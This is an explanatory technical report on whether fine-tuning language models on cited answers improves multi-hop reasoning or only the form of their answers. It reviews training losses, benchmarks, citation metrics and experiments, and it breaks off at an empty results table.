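# Does Fine-Tuning Models to Cite Sources Improve Multi-Hop Reasoning or Only the Form of Answers?

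## How models are trained to cite, and what multi-hop questions ask of them

Language models can answer factual questions fluently without showing where the facts came from. Developers therefore train models to cite, which means attaching to a statement a pointer to the passage that supports it. They commonly do this by further training an existing model on example answers that contain citations. Some models trained this way also do better on multi-hop questions, which require several facts in sequence, with each step (or hop) using the result of the one before. Researchers disagree about why. Citing might improve the model's reasoning or only change how its answers look, or the improvement might come from the worked steps and rewards that accompany the citations in training.

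### The training loss

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on pairs of a prompt and a reference answer. At each position in the reference answer the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that really comes next. For a prompt $x$ and a reference answer of tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, the loss that training tries to lower is

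$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

averaged over all the examples. Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the next reference token after the prompt and the earlier reference tokens. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.05 adds about 3. As Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, point out, this treats every reference token as the one correct continuation, even where a different wording or a different line of reasoning would have served as well.

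The training loss treats citation markers like any other tokens. If the reference answer has "[17]" after a statement, and the model gave "17" a probability of 0.05, the loss grows by about 3, as it would for a word with the same probability. The loss does not measure whether passage 17 supports the statement or whether the model used the passage.

Citation markers are awkward to train on, however. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C2-Cite*, observe that a bracketed number normally takes several tokens, and they suspect that pre-training leaves models treating such symbols as generic placeholders with little connection to any particular document. The brackets should be easy to learn, since they appear after nearly every sentence, but the number between them depends on the sources. Markers are also rare compared with ordinary words. *ReCite* (2026) fine-tunes a small model to find where a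 text needs citations, and it gives the markers extra weight because it reports that the standard loss favours ordinary tokens.

### From browser demonstrations to cited reasoning

The first systems trained to cite sources had little to do with multi-hop reasoning. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with a text-based web browser. The model had to collect quotations as references while it browsed, so that human raters could judge the accuracy of its answers without doing the research themselves.

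A few months later DeepMind followed with GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that backs its claims with verbatim quotations. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) write that they used SFT to teach the quotation syntax and give the model a baseline level of ability. They ran it for just 60 steps of 128 examples each, hoping to preserve the model's general capabilities. The largest model then produced perfect verbatim quotations about 75% of the time on questions it had not trained on. Reinforcement learning from human preferences later tuned what it quoted.

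For a while, a lack of training data limited this work. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark for cited answers, but included no training set because none of its source datasets had example citations. Later groups had strong models write the examples. *LongCite* (2024) used existing models to build LongCite-45k, a set of answers with sentence-level citations, and fine-tuned two open models of 8 and 9 billion parameters on it. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of evidence-based text generation, counts 28 papers on the topic in 2023 and 96 in 2024. Of the 134 papers it covers, 45% train a model, most often by supervised fine-tuning.

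In *Making Long-Context Language Models Better Multi-Hop Reasoners*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) applied the method to multi-hop questions. They had ChatGPT write reasoning with citations and quotations for 5,000 questions, discarded every example with a wrong answer or a faulty citation, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the remaining 1,358. In this report, citation fine-tuning means SFT of this kind, on example answers that contain citations to source passages. The dispute over whether it improves reasoning begins with this paper, because Li and colleagues treated citing as a means to better reasoning.

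### What a citation can look like

The most common form of citation is a marker after each sentence. In the ALCE benchmark, the sources are 100-word passages, short enough for a person to check, and a sentence may cite up to three of them. Schreieder and colleagues find in-line citations of this general kind in 62% of the studies they surveyed. Other systems print a separate list of references alongside the answer, so the reader can see what the sources were but not which statement each one supports.

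Li and colleagues put the citation marker after each step of the reasoning and call the result a chain-of-citation. Their chain-of-quote adds a few words copied from the cited passage. GopherCite also quotes, but in a different order, writing a claim, then a document's title, then the quotation in one string.

The order in which a model writes its answer and its citations affects whether citing can help it reason. In GopherCite's string, the answer is complete before the model starts on the evidence, so the quotation cannot have helped produce it. In a chain-of-citation, the model writes the first marker before the second step, so the marker could in principle affect what follows. Post-hoc systems, as *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) calls them, separate answering from citing even further by drafting the whole answer first and adding citations in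 a second pass. The finished text may look the same either way, and a citation that fits its sentence is faithful only if the model actually relied on the cited passage.

### A question with three hops

Li and colleagues illustrate their formats with a three-hop question about the band that played the Crush Tour. It asks for the genre of that band's record label.

1. The band that performed on the Crush Tour is Bon Jovi.
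2. Bon Jovi's record label is Island Records.
3. The genre of Island Records is jazz.

The steps have to come in this order because nobody can look up the label before identifying the band. A model that loses track of the label and answers about the band instead will output "rock".

The question is open-book, meaning that the prompt includes source passages; in a closed-book test the model would have to answer from memory. The passages that matter here are numbers 8, 17 and 19. The rest are distractors, irrelevant passages placed among the relevant ones, and at least two of them (*Jamal Plays Jamal* and *Top and Bottom Brass*) are about jazz albums. A model can give its answer in several ways:

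- **Bare answer:** Jazz.
- **Chain of steps:** Bon Jovi performed on the Crush Tour. Bon Jovi's label is Island Records. Island Records' genre is jazz. The answer is: jazz.
- **Chain-of-citation:** Bon Jovi performed on the Crush Tour (8). Bon Jovi's label is Island Records (17). Island Records' genre is jazz (19). The answer is: jazz.

In the third version, unlike the first, the model writes out its steps and cites them. An experiment that compares only these two versions cannot separate the effect of writing out the steps from the effect of citing them.

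Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) explain in *MuSiQue* why long chains are hard. If a model gets each hop right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes a chain of $k$ hops with probability at most $p^k$. At $p = 0.9$, that is 73% for three hops and 66% for four. Raising $p$ to 0.95 lifts the three-hop figure to 86%, so a modest gain on single hops would produce a larger gain on the whole question.

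Most of the questions used in this debate come from three datasets. HotpotQA (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) has about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about pairs of Wikipedia passages, marking the sentences that support each answer. Its standard test mixes the two needed passages with eight distractors. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) presents 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of 192,606 questions generated from templates using Wikipedia and the structured database Wikidata. Each question comes with the facts that link it to its answer. Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue's roughly 25,000 questions by combining two to four single-hop questions so that each step would need the answer to the one before. According to *ConRAG* (2026), each MuSiQue question comes with 20 paragraphs, including one supporting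 paragraph per hop. All three datasets contain some questions that a model can answer by a shortcut such as keyword matching, though MuSiQue was designed to make this difficult.

### Scoring the answer

Exact match and token F1 come from *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier reading-comprehension dataset. The scorer first lowercases both answers and removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is then 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise. For example, "Jazz." scores 1 against the reference "jazz", and "jazz music" scores 0.

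Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. *BOS Summary* (2026) writes out the standard calculation: precision $P$ is the number of shared tokens divided by the number in the model's answer, recall $R$ is the same number divided by the number in the reference, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

For "jazz music", $P = 1/2$ and $R = 1$, so $F_1 = 2/3$. For "The genre is jazz", three tokens remain after the article is removed, so $P = 1/3$ and $F_1$ falls to 1/2, although all of these answers are right. Human readers lose points this way too. On SQuAD's test set they reached 77.0% exact match against 86.8% F1, mostly because they included or left out inessential words. Scorers often reduce the problem by reading only what follows a fixed phrase, such as the "The answer is:" that Li and colleagues require. But the model must have learned to write that phrase, so a gain in answer scores can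 be partly a gain in form.

### Scoring the citations

In a flawed version of the cited chain, the model cites passage 8 for the band, nothing for the label, and passage 17 for the genre, then answers "jazz". Exact match and token F1 are both 1. The citations compare as follows with the reference evidence, which is passage 8 for the band, 17 for the label, and 19 for the genre.

- **Citation format rate** is the share of answers that contain at least one citation in the required syntax, right or wrong. This answer counts in full.
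- **Citation precision** is the share of the citations given that are right. The model gave two, and only the first belongs where it stands, so precision is 1/2.
- **Citation recall** is the share of the needed citations that the answer gives. Three steps needed one each and one step got it, so recall is 1/3.
- **Evidence recall** is the share of the reference passages that the answer cites anywhere. Passages 8 and 17 both appear, which makes 2/3.

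Papers often combine precision and recall into a citation F1 using the same formula as above, as *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) does. Here the citation F1 is 0.4.

These calculations need a dataset that lists the right passages. Where there is none, most work follows Gao and colleagues, who use a natural language inference model, which judges whether one text entails another. A sentence has a recall of 1 if its cited passages, joined together, entail it, and 0 otherwise, including when it cites nothing. A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not entail the sentence on its own and the other cited passages together still do.

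The two methods can disagree even about a good answer. In the chain-of-quote version of the Crush Tour answer, the words copied from passage 19 describe *The Antidote*, a debut album by an English jazz musician. Citing passage 19 is correct according to a list of reference passages, but an inference model might well classify a passage about one album as not entailing a claim about the genre of a whole record label. Papers report results from both methods as "citation precision" and "citation recall", so figures from different papers are often not comparable.

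### Three things that can improve separately

A model trained to cite may improve the form of its citations, its choice of passages, or the reasoning that leads to its answer. These are only loosely related, as the Crush Tour question shows. Passages 1, 2 and 3 in the table are distractors.

| What the model writes | Has a citation | Citation recall | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jazz" and nothing else | No | 0 | 1 |
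| Three correct steps, no markers, "jazz" | No | 0 | 1 |
| Three correct steps citing 8, 17 and 19, "jazz" | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Three correct steps citing 1, 2 and 3, "jazz" | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Steps citing 8, 17 and 19, but ending in "rock" | Yes | 1 | 0 |

Training that moved a model from the second row to the fourth would teach it only the form of an answer. A model that moves from the fourth row to the third gets better at finding sources, but its answer doesn't change. Only a move out of the last row changes whether the model gets the question right.

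Reasoning is the hardest of the three to observe because no column measures it directly. The first two rows have identical scores, and a model could have produced the bare "jazz" by working through all three hops or by picking up a word that appears throughout the context. Ho and colleagues tried to measure reasoning more directly in 2WikiMultiHopQA by asking for the linking facts as well as the answer. Their joint exact match is 1 only if the answer, supporting sentences and linking facts are all correct.

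The difference matters in practice to people who check AI answers. *Reading Citations from Attention* describes citations as the main means by which users verify a claim against its source, and warns that a marker generated as text may not reflect the evidence the model used. Someone who opens passage 8, finds Bon Jovi there and stops checking has verified only one of three hops. If fine-tuning has improved only the form of answers, they will seem better supported but be wrong as often as before. Even a thorough check has limits. Menick and colleagues found that GopherCite could pick misleading evidence from authoritative sources, so a false claim could be backed by a genuine quotation.

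## The case that citation fine-tuning teaches only form

The most sceptical view is that a model fine-tuned on cited answers learns what such answers look like, including where readers expect citations, but gets no better at finding evidence or connecting one fact to the next. An argument about the training loss and a large experiment on legal contracts support this view, and a smaller experiment on meaningless tokens adds an analogy.

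### The argument from the training loss

The argument runs as follows:

1. SFT raises the probability of every token in the reference answer, whatever the token is for.
2. Across a set of cited answers, the syntax and position of the citations stay the same, while the passage that a citation should point to changes from one example to the next.
3. A model can therefore learn to write well-formed citations in the right places without learning to tell which passage supports a statement.

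The first premise follows from the definition of the loss, and a model can have a low loss yet produce useless output. Pandya (2026), in *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, fine-tuned six models to answer in English and Hindi with numbered citations. After one stage of training, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL had a lower evaluation loss than two smaller models of the same family, yet it produced empty text for every test question. The loss evaluation supplied the correct earlier tokens at each position, so it did not measure what the model would write unaided.

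The second premise can be tested with a method built for tool-using agents, not citations. In *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took 1% of a training set, shuffled the answers so that they no longer matched their questions, and fine-tuned a model on the shuffled data. They then compared the loss on each token before and after fine-tuning. If the loss on a token falls, the model can predict it without the right question, and they class it as boilerplate. They call the remaining tokens, which depend on the particular question, reasoning tokens. In the Crush Tour answer, the parentheses would count as boilerplate because they would still follow every step after a shuffle, but the number 17 inside them would not, because it depends on the question.

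Ye and colleagues argue that ordinary SFT overfits to boilerplate. When they gave more weight to whichever group of tokens had the higher loss, usually the reasoning tokens, the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on four agent benchmarks rose from 52.5 to 59.3. Ordinary SFT had evidently left something unlearned, but this doesn't show that it taught only form.

The third premise is where the argument needs care, because it establishes what a model *can* do and not what it will do. Suppose the prompt contains $K$ numbered passages and the reference answer cites one of them. A model that has learned only the syntax has to spread its probability evenly over the numbers, and its loss on the number is

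$$-\log \frac{1}{K} = \log K.$$

With 20 passages, as in MuSiQue, guessing uniformly gives a loss of about 3 nats per citation, while a model that can identify the right passage has a loss close to zero. So once the model has learned the syntax, training still pushes it to link each statement to its source, provided that the prompt contains what it needs to find that source. *LongCite*'s training data meets this condition because, as *SelfCite* (2025) explains, the method splits each document into sentences and puts an identifier before each one, so the model can always copy the correct identifier from the prompt.

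It is hard to judge from citation scores alone whether models use that opportunity. In Pandya's experiments the passages were also numbered in the prompt. Before fine-tuning, Flan-T5-XL had a citation F1 of 0.955 on the English questions, but its BLEU score, which measures overlap with the reference wording on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.002. Pandya concludes that the model had the form of a cited answer without the substance. After fine-tuning, five of the six models, ranging from 250 million to 7 billion parameters, reached an English citation F1 of 0.980. Models this different are unlikely to be equally good at matching claims to evidence, so much of the score may come from a simple habit, perhaps citing the same passage number each time.

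The sixth model, a 1-billion-parameter Llama, showed the opposite pattern. Its rate of unsupported claims in English fell from 81% to zero on an automatic measure, even though it stopped citing sources in English altogether. How well answers are grounded and how well citations are formed can apparently improve independently.

### 80,000 answers about contracts

The fullest evidence for the sceptical view comes from *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), although the paper's aim was to find a cheap way to produce multi-hop training questions from specialised documents. The researchers used CUAD, a public collection of 510 legal contracts, and first set aside 102 of them for testing.

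A language model first broke each contract into small question-and-answer facts. Each fact received a sequential identifier, written as "ID_" and a number. A search algorithm then linked related facts into chains. For each chain, a stronger "teacher" model (Gemini or DeepSeek) wrote a complex question meant to require the whole chain, along with an answer that cited the facts by identifier. An automatic check rejected malformed output but did not test whether the cited facts supported the answer.

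Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 80,000 of these examples in a single pass. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The main test consisted of closed-book questions about the held-out contracts. The figures below are percentages.

| Author of the test answers | Model | Token F1 | Citation format rate | Evidence recall |
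|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Before fine-tuning | 21.66 | 53.98 | 2.74 |
| Gemini | After fine-tuning | 38.58 | 89.04 | 2.34 |
| DeepSeek | Before fine-tuning | 18.99 | 50.54 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek | After fine-tuning | 37.19 | 85.99 | 0.36 |

Token F1 rose by 17 to 18 points, on short and long chains alike, and the format rate by about 35. Evidence recall fell slightly. (The original model already used the required syntax in half its answers, presumably because the prompt asked for it.)

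More training data improved the format of answers but not evidence recall. On the Gemini test set, going from 20,000 to 80,000 examples raised token F1 from 22.60% to 38.58% and the format rate from 63.33% to 89.04%, while evidence recall slipped from 2.69% to 2.34%. At 20,000 examples, token F1 was less than one point above the original model's, but the format rate was already nine points above. This order fits the argument from the loss, in which the repeated parts are learned first. The larger runs also made more updates to the weights, roughly 1,250 against 310, so it is unclear how much of the later improvement came from new examples and how much from longer training.

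Another comparison varied the quality of the chains. The teacher could turn only 22.0% of randomly linked chains into valid examples, which limited the supply to about 18,000 examples, compared with 94.5% of the chains built by the search algorithm. When Chen and colleagues trained on 18,000 examples of each kind, token F1 was 22.51% with random chains and 22.66% with the better ones. If the model were learning to connect facts, the better chains should have produced a larger gain. But neither run raised F1 much above the original 21.66%, so the model learned little of any kind that chain quality could have affected.

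The model learned at least something beyond a single teacher's style. It scored 39.28% on the DeepSeek test set when trained on Gemini's answers, and 38.27% on the Gemini test set when trained on DeepSeek's. But both teachers followed the same template, which a model could learn from either.

The model gained 17 points without access to the contract. It cannot determine an unseen agreement's notice period or governing law unless the question reveals them. It can draw on the usual content of such clauses and learn the typical length and phrasing of the answers. Chen and colleagues themselves note that token F1 can reward longer answers, repeated legal terms and even the citation template. Most of the improvement is therefore probably in wording and general legal knowledge.

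### Citation as a suffix

Chen and colleagues next added clauses retrieved from the contracts to the prompt, keeping the same trained models and questions. They also trained another model on the original 80,000 examples plus 20,000 open-book ones, some with clean source text and others with noisy or incomplete text. All figures are again percentages. The last column divides evidence recall by format rate, which gives the average recall among answers that cite anything.

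| Training data | Test | Token F1 | Format rate | Evidence recall | Recall where the answer cites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini answers | Closed-book | 38.58 | 89.04 | 2.34 | 2.6 |
| Gemini answers | Open-book | 28.35 | 8.25 | 2.50 | 30.3 |
| DeepSeek answers | Closed-book | 37.19 | 85.99 | 0.36 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek answers | Open-book | 23.75 | 3.42 | 0.34 | 9.9 |
| Mixed | Closed-book | 42.72 | 95.62 | 2.41 | 2.5 |
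| Mixed | Open-book | 45.55 | 20.57 | 2.45 | 11.9 |

The models trained only on closed-book examples almost stopped citing when they were given source text, and their token F1 fell by 10 points in one case and 13 in the other. Moving the clauses from the user's message to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, made no material difference.

The paper calls this pattern "citation-as-suffix". Every answer in the training data ended with identifiers, so the model learned to put identifiers at the end of its answers. This habit depended on the prompt having a particular format, and a long block of retrieved text changed that format. Chen and colleagues argue that a model that grounded its citations in evidence would have cited at least as reliably once the evidence was in the prompt.

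Mixed training raised open-book token F1 to 45.55%, above the same model's closed-book score, but four in five answers still had no citation. So a model can learn to use source text better, or at least to write answers closer to the reference, without learning to cite it. Chen and colleagues conclude that reliable citation would need a different training signal, one that makes citation depend on whether the prompt contains evidence.

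The models were also tested for reasoning gains outside the law, using 3,500 questions from HotpotQA and 1,500 from MuSiQue, again closed-book and with no further training. On HotpotQA, token F1 rose from 22.97% to 23.53% for the model trained on Gemini's answers and to 23.56% for the one trained on DeepSeek's. These gains are statistically significant but very small. On MuSiQue, scores rose from 13.14% to 13.65% and 13.61%, differences that could be due to chance. Average scores on four tasks from LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests, fell from 91.90% to 91.71% and 90.86%, though scores that high leave little room for improvement.

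### Could the tests have found anything else?

The flat evidence recall is the weakest part of the case, though it looks like the most damaging result. A counter assigned the clause identifiers, so they had nothing to do with what the clauses said, and the test contracts were new to the model. Even a perfect legal reasoner could not have worked out the right numbers, so closed-book evidence recall could hardly have risen, whatever the training had taught.

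Training could not fix this. The training contracts produced 69,654 facts, so a model guessing evenly among them would have a loss of about 11 on each identifier. That loss gave the model a strong push to improve, but in a closed-book prompt it could do so only by memorising which identifier went with which fact. Identifiers memorised from one set of contracts are useless for another. A fairer closed-book test would have asked about the training contracts, since the model had at least seen the right identifiers for those.

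Other experiments confirm that the obstacle was the missing link rather than the arbitrary numbers. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 100,000 short documents about fictional people. They placed a document's identifier, a random eight-digit string, after each of its sentences. They then used half of the documents to teach the model to answer questions with citations. When they asked about the other half, the model's first choice of identifier was right for 39.8% of its correct answers. The model had read those documents with their identifiers but had never practised citing them. The identifier also had to be close to the fact. When it appeared only once, at the start or end of a document, results were poor unless the model learned to write out the rest of the document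 before citing it.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, separate the two kinds of training more directly. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B to cite documents by title and tested it closed-book on questions about invented documents. Citation fine-tuning alone gave a citation precision of 0.9%, compared with 24.4% when they first trained the model on many restatements of each document's facts, paired with its title. On questions based on Wikipedia, citation fine-tuning alone reached 20.0%, because the model had already memorised many Wikipedia titles, which are often just the name of the thing asked about.

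Citation fine-tuning seems able to draw out links between facts and sources that earlier training formed, but poor at forming new ones. Memorising the identifiers is not enough either. In Huang and colleagues' tests, simply repeating the documents raised the score for naming a document from its full text from 27.0% to 74.6%, but the score for naming the source of the model's own answers fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. For closed-book citing, this supports the sceptics, because citation fine-tuning adds little beyond markers where the link is missing. It does not settle what happens when the sources are in the prompt.

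The open-book test of the contract models should have answered that, but Chen and colleagues do not say whether the retrieved clauses added to the prompt included their identifiers. If they did, the models left out identifiers they could have copied, which is strong evidence for a suffix habit. If they did not, the models had nothing to cite, so omitting citations was not a failure and was arguably better than inventing them, as the models did in the closed-book setting. The same uncertainty applies to the 20,000 open-book examples in the mixed training.

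The last column of the table complicates this case. In the open-book test, the model trained on Gemini's answers rarely cited, but when it did, it recovered about 30% of the reference facts, against 2.6% closed-book, so it doesn't seem to have been adding citations blindly. The original model's score of 2.74%, before it had seen any identifiers, is also odd, because the test contracts contain 16,672 facts and citing five at random would recover around 0.03%. The prompts may have revealed some identifiers, possibly because the teacher wrote them into a few of the questions and every version of the model copied them. That would explain why evidence recall barely moved in any condition, and it would mean that these models can cite an identifier they can see.

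The transfer results are also limited because closed-book HotpotQA questions test whether the model remembers the facts as well as whether it can combine them. Fine-tuning on contracts teaches it nothing about bands or record labels, so it could get better at combining facts and still answer wrongly because it doesn't know them. Supplying the passages with the same questions would have made the test more sensitive to such an improvement.

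A more basic problem is the lack of a matched control, a second model trained on the same questions and answers with only the citations removed. Without one, it is impossible to tell whether the identifiers increased the gain in token F1, reduced it or had no effect. The open-book comparison also omits the original model, so it is unclear how much of the fall in token F1 comes from the fine-tuning and how much from the difficulty of the longer prompt. All the results come from one base model, and the main comparisons each rely on a single training run.

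Finally, the citations in the contract experiment came after the answer, like GopherCite's quotations, so they could not have influenced it. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about whether a chain-of-citation helps.

Part of the sceptical case still holds. The experiment shows that a model can go from citing in half its answers to citing in nine out of ten without improving which evidence it cites, so a rising format rate is not a sign of better grounding. The citing habit, and much of the gain in token F1, can also depend on the layout of the prompt. And the model gained 17 points on synthetic questions but almost none on questions that people wrote or checked. However, these results do not support the general claim that citation fine-tuning can teach only form, because the main test gave the model nothing else to learn about citing.

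Chen and colleagues claim less than a sceptic might want. They describe the gain as adaptation to a legal style and a citation template, limit that claim to closed-book questions, and say that their measures do not directly test multi-hop reasoning. They call for checks on whether each hop is necessary and whether each cited fact supports the answer. Their firmest claim is that the closed-book system is unsafe wherever a lay reader might mistake an answer ending in a row of identifiers for one backed by real clauses.

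### Copying tokens without their benefit

An experiment on arithmetic shows how a model can imitate the visible part of a skill and miss the rest. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) studied filler tokens, which are fixed sequences, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, placed between a question and its answer. The filler contains no information about either. With this filler and no written working, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. Qwen3-235B, a weaker open model, gained nothing from the same sequence.

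Baherwani and colleagues then tried to transfer the benefit to Qwen3-235B, using SFT to train it to reproduce Claude Opus 4.5's filler sequences before answering. They varied the filler (counting or rows of dots), the loss (on the whole output or only the answer), and the training problems (all of them or only those Claude had solved). In every version, Qwen learned to produce the filler and its arithmetic improved, but it did just as well when it left the filler out. They explain that filler helps Claude through internal computation that the tokens do not record, so copying the tokens cannot transfer the benefit.

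Testing the fine-tuned model with and without the filler showed that the filler tokens were not responsible for its better arithmetic. Without that comparison, the researchers might have credited the filler, because the model both wrote filler and calculated better after fine-tuning. Studies that report better answers after citation fine-tuning could make the same mistake about citations if they have no control without them.

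Filler is only partly analogous to citations, because it is identical for every question and a model can learn nothing from it beyond the sequence itself. A correct citation depends on the question and on what the passages contain, so when the passages are in the prompt, a model that learns to predict the right number must learn something about where the evidence is.

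## The case that citing while reasoning improves the reasoning

Li and colleagues base their case on the possibility that a citation written inside a chain of steps can influence the answer. They argue that models with long prompts lose the relevant passage among the distractors and often fail to use a passage even after finding it. As evidence of this failure to use passages, they cite *Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2023), which found that putting the question before the documents helped models retrieve information but did not improve their answers.

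Having to cite each step should help with both weaknesses, because it splits a hard task into two easier ones, finding a passage and drawing a claim from it. To write "Bon Jovi's label is Island Records (17)", a model has to find the passage that connects the band to the label, so it is less likely to use the distractors about jazz albums. It should also skip fewer steps, because a chain that jumped from the Crush Tour straight to "jazz" would have no passage to cite for the jump.

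*RecaLLM* (Whitecross and Rahimi, 2026) describes a problem that citing might relieve. The researchers gave five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a long list of keys and values. In one task the prompt named the key to look up, and in the other the model had to solve a maths problem to work out the key. The models did the maths well at every prompt length, but they retrieved the value much less reliably after reasoning than when the prompt named the key. Even when the researchers inserted the correct key and the exact text leading up to the value, the models often made the value up. Whitecross and Rahimi suspect that a model's own reasoning text acts as a distractor. This could affect multi-hop questions, where every lookup after the first follows some reasoning.

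This argument supports quoting more than numbering, because a copied sentence puts the evidence beside the step that needs it and a marker like "(17)" does not. In a chain-of-citation, the claim also comes before the marker, which weakens the argument because the model has already written the claim when it names the passage. Training the model to write markers could still help if it taught the model to locate the passage before writing the claim, but that effect is indirect and needs evidence.

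### Prompting models to cite

Li and colleagues first tested prompting without any training. They gave ChatGPT and Claude-instant, two commercial models from 2023 that newer ones have since replaced, five worked examples and asked for one of four kinds of answer. The chain-of-citation instructions differed from those for a plain chain of steps only in requiring citations, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of citing. The table shows the percentage of exact matches on 500 questions from each dataset, averaged over three runs. 2Wiki is short for 2WikiMultiHopQA.

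| Model | Dataset | Bare answer | Chain of steps | Chain-of-citation | Chain-of-quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | MuSiQue | 15.8 | 36.2 | 37.0 | 36.4 |
| ChatGPT | 2Wiki | 46.2 | 55.2 | 55.4 | 54.0 |
| ChatGPT | HotpotQA | 51.0 | 56.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 |
| Claude-instant | MuSiQue | 26.2 | 26.0 | 32.2 | 30.2 |
| Claude-instant | 2Wiki | 47.0 | 40.8 | 53.4 | 49.8 |
| Claude-instant | HotpotQA | 54.4 | 20.2 | 54.2 | 50.8 |

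Writing out the steps more than doubled ChatGPT's MuSiQue score, and citing sources for them added 0.8 points. Citing added 0.2 and 1.8 points on the other two datasets. Differences this small could easily be chance. A score near 37% on 500 questions has a standard error of about two points, though testing both prompts on the same questions removes some of that noise.

Claude-instant gained much more from citing, but partly because its plain chains did so badly. On HotpotQA they scored 34 points below its bare answers, and on that dataset's comparison questions they scored 4.5%, against 62.5% for bare answers. Many of the plain chains probably never reached the phrase "The answer is:" that the scorer looks for, since thinking first does not make a model lose the ability to compare two things. The prompt to cite probably just happened to make more chains end in the expected format. The 6-point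 gain on MuSiQue is harder to dismiss, because plain chains did about as well as bare answers there.

Chain-of-quote did slightly worse than chain-of-citation in all six rows. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of copying text exactly, which fits what Whitecross and Rahimi later found about retrieval after reasoning.

The results were mixed for small open models. Citing raised the score of LongChat, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 9.7% to 11.0% on MuSiQue but lowered it from 27.1% to 24.5% on 2Wiki. A similar model, LongLoRA, lost about 7 points on both 2Wiki and HotpotQA. Li and colleagues therefore turned to training.

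### Fine-tuning Vicuna on cited chains

Only 1,358 of the 5,000 chains that ChatGPT wrote for MuSiQue training questions passed the filter. Wrong answers were the most common fault, at 58%. The filter also removed chains with invented citations or quotations, citations to the wrong passage, repeated citations, and quotations that were very short or copied a whole document. Chains for questions with more hops failed more often, so 82% of the remaining examples had two hops and fewer than 4% had four.

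A graduate student checked 100 of these chains and found reasoning problems in 19, although every one ended in the right answer. In 15 of the 19, the chain left out a necessary step. The flawed share was 12% for two-hop questions, 39% for three-hop questions and 50% for four-hop questions (just three of six chains). So the teacher cited real and relevant passages but still skipped steps, which citing is supposed to prevent. Another 9% of the sampled questions had shortcuts.

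Li and colleagues used the examples to train Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, on four tasks:

- **Answer prediction:** give the answer alone.
- **Chain generation:** write the steps, then the answer.
- **Learning to attribute:** write the steps with citations, then the answer.
- **Quotation finding:** pick out the quotations that matter for the question.

For all but the last task they doubled the data by varying the number of distractors and shuffling the documents. They also mixed in an equal amount of general instruction data to protect the model's other abilities. (The protection backfired. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general chat ability, fell from 6.07 to 4.98, and Vicuna trained on the general data alone fell even further, to 4.85.)

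When asked to cite, the fine-tuned model scored 38.1% on MuSiQue, 47.4% on 2Wiki and 52.1% on HotpotQA. It slightly outscored ChatGPT on MuSiQue and trailed it by 6 to 8 points on the other two. Untuned Vicuna scored 0.0%, 28.4% and 33.1%.

The jump from 0 to 38 on MuSiQue overstates how much fine-tuning improved reasoning. Vicuna's zero reflects a collapse on very long prompts, and much of what fine-tuning did was to prevent that collapse. Vicuna's prompt was much longer because it included five worked examples, each with its own set of documents, while the fine-tuned model received none. Li and colleagues print two of Vicuna's failed answers, "The answer is: The answer is a question" and "the university". When they varied the share of distractors, Vicuna's MuSiQue score moved by 33 points, so at its best it must have answered about a third of the questions correctly.

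The same experiment provides the evidence on distraction. Between no distractors and the maximum, the fine-tuned model's MuSiQue score varied by 11.7 points when it cited, compared with 33 for Vicuna. But the fine-tuned model's score varied by only 12.1 points when it wrote its chains without citing, so its robustness may well have come from training with varied numbers of distractors. On 2Wiki, however, citing narrowed the range from 7.9 points to 5.4.

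Li and colleagues also report that citing generally made models' scores vary less under noise. Some of that stability came from scores that were lower to begin with and so had less room to fall. With citations, LongLoRA's range on HotpotQA shrank from 33.5 points to 21.2, but its score with all the distractors present also dropped, from 11.4% to 4.4%.

### What the citations added

Li and colleagues trained versions of the model with some of the tasks left out, and these ablations show that little of the gain came from citing. The first four rows add tasks one at a time, and the last two are for models trained on a single task. All the models use the doubled data, and scores are exact-match percentages.

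| Training tasks | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
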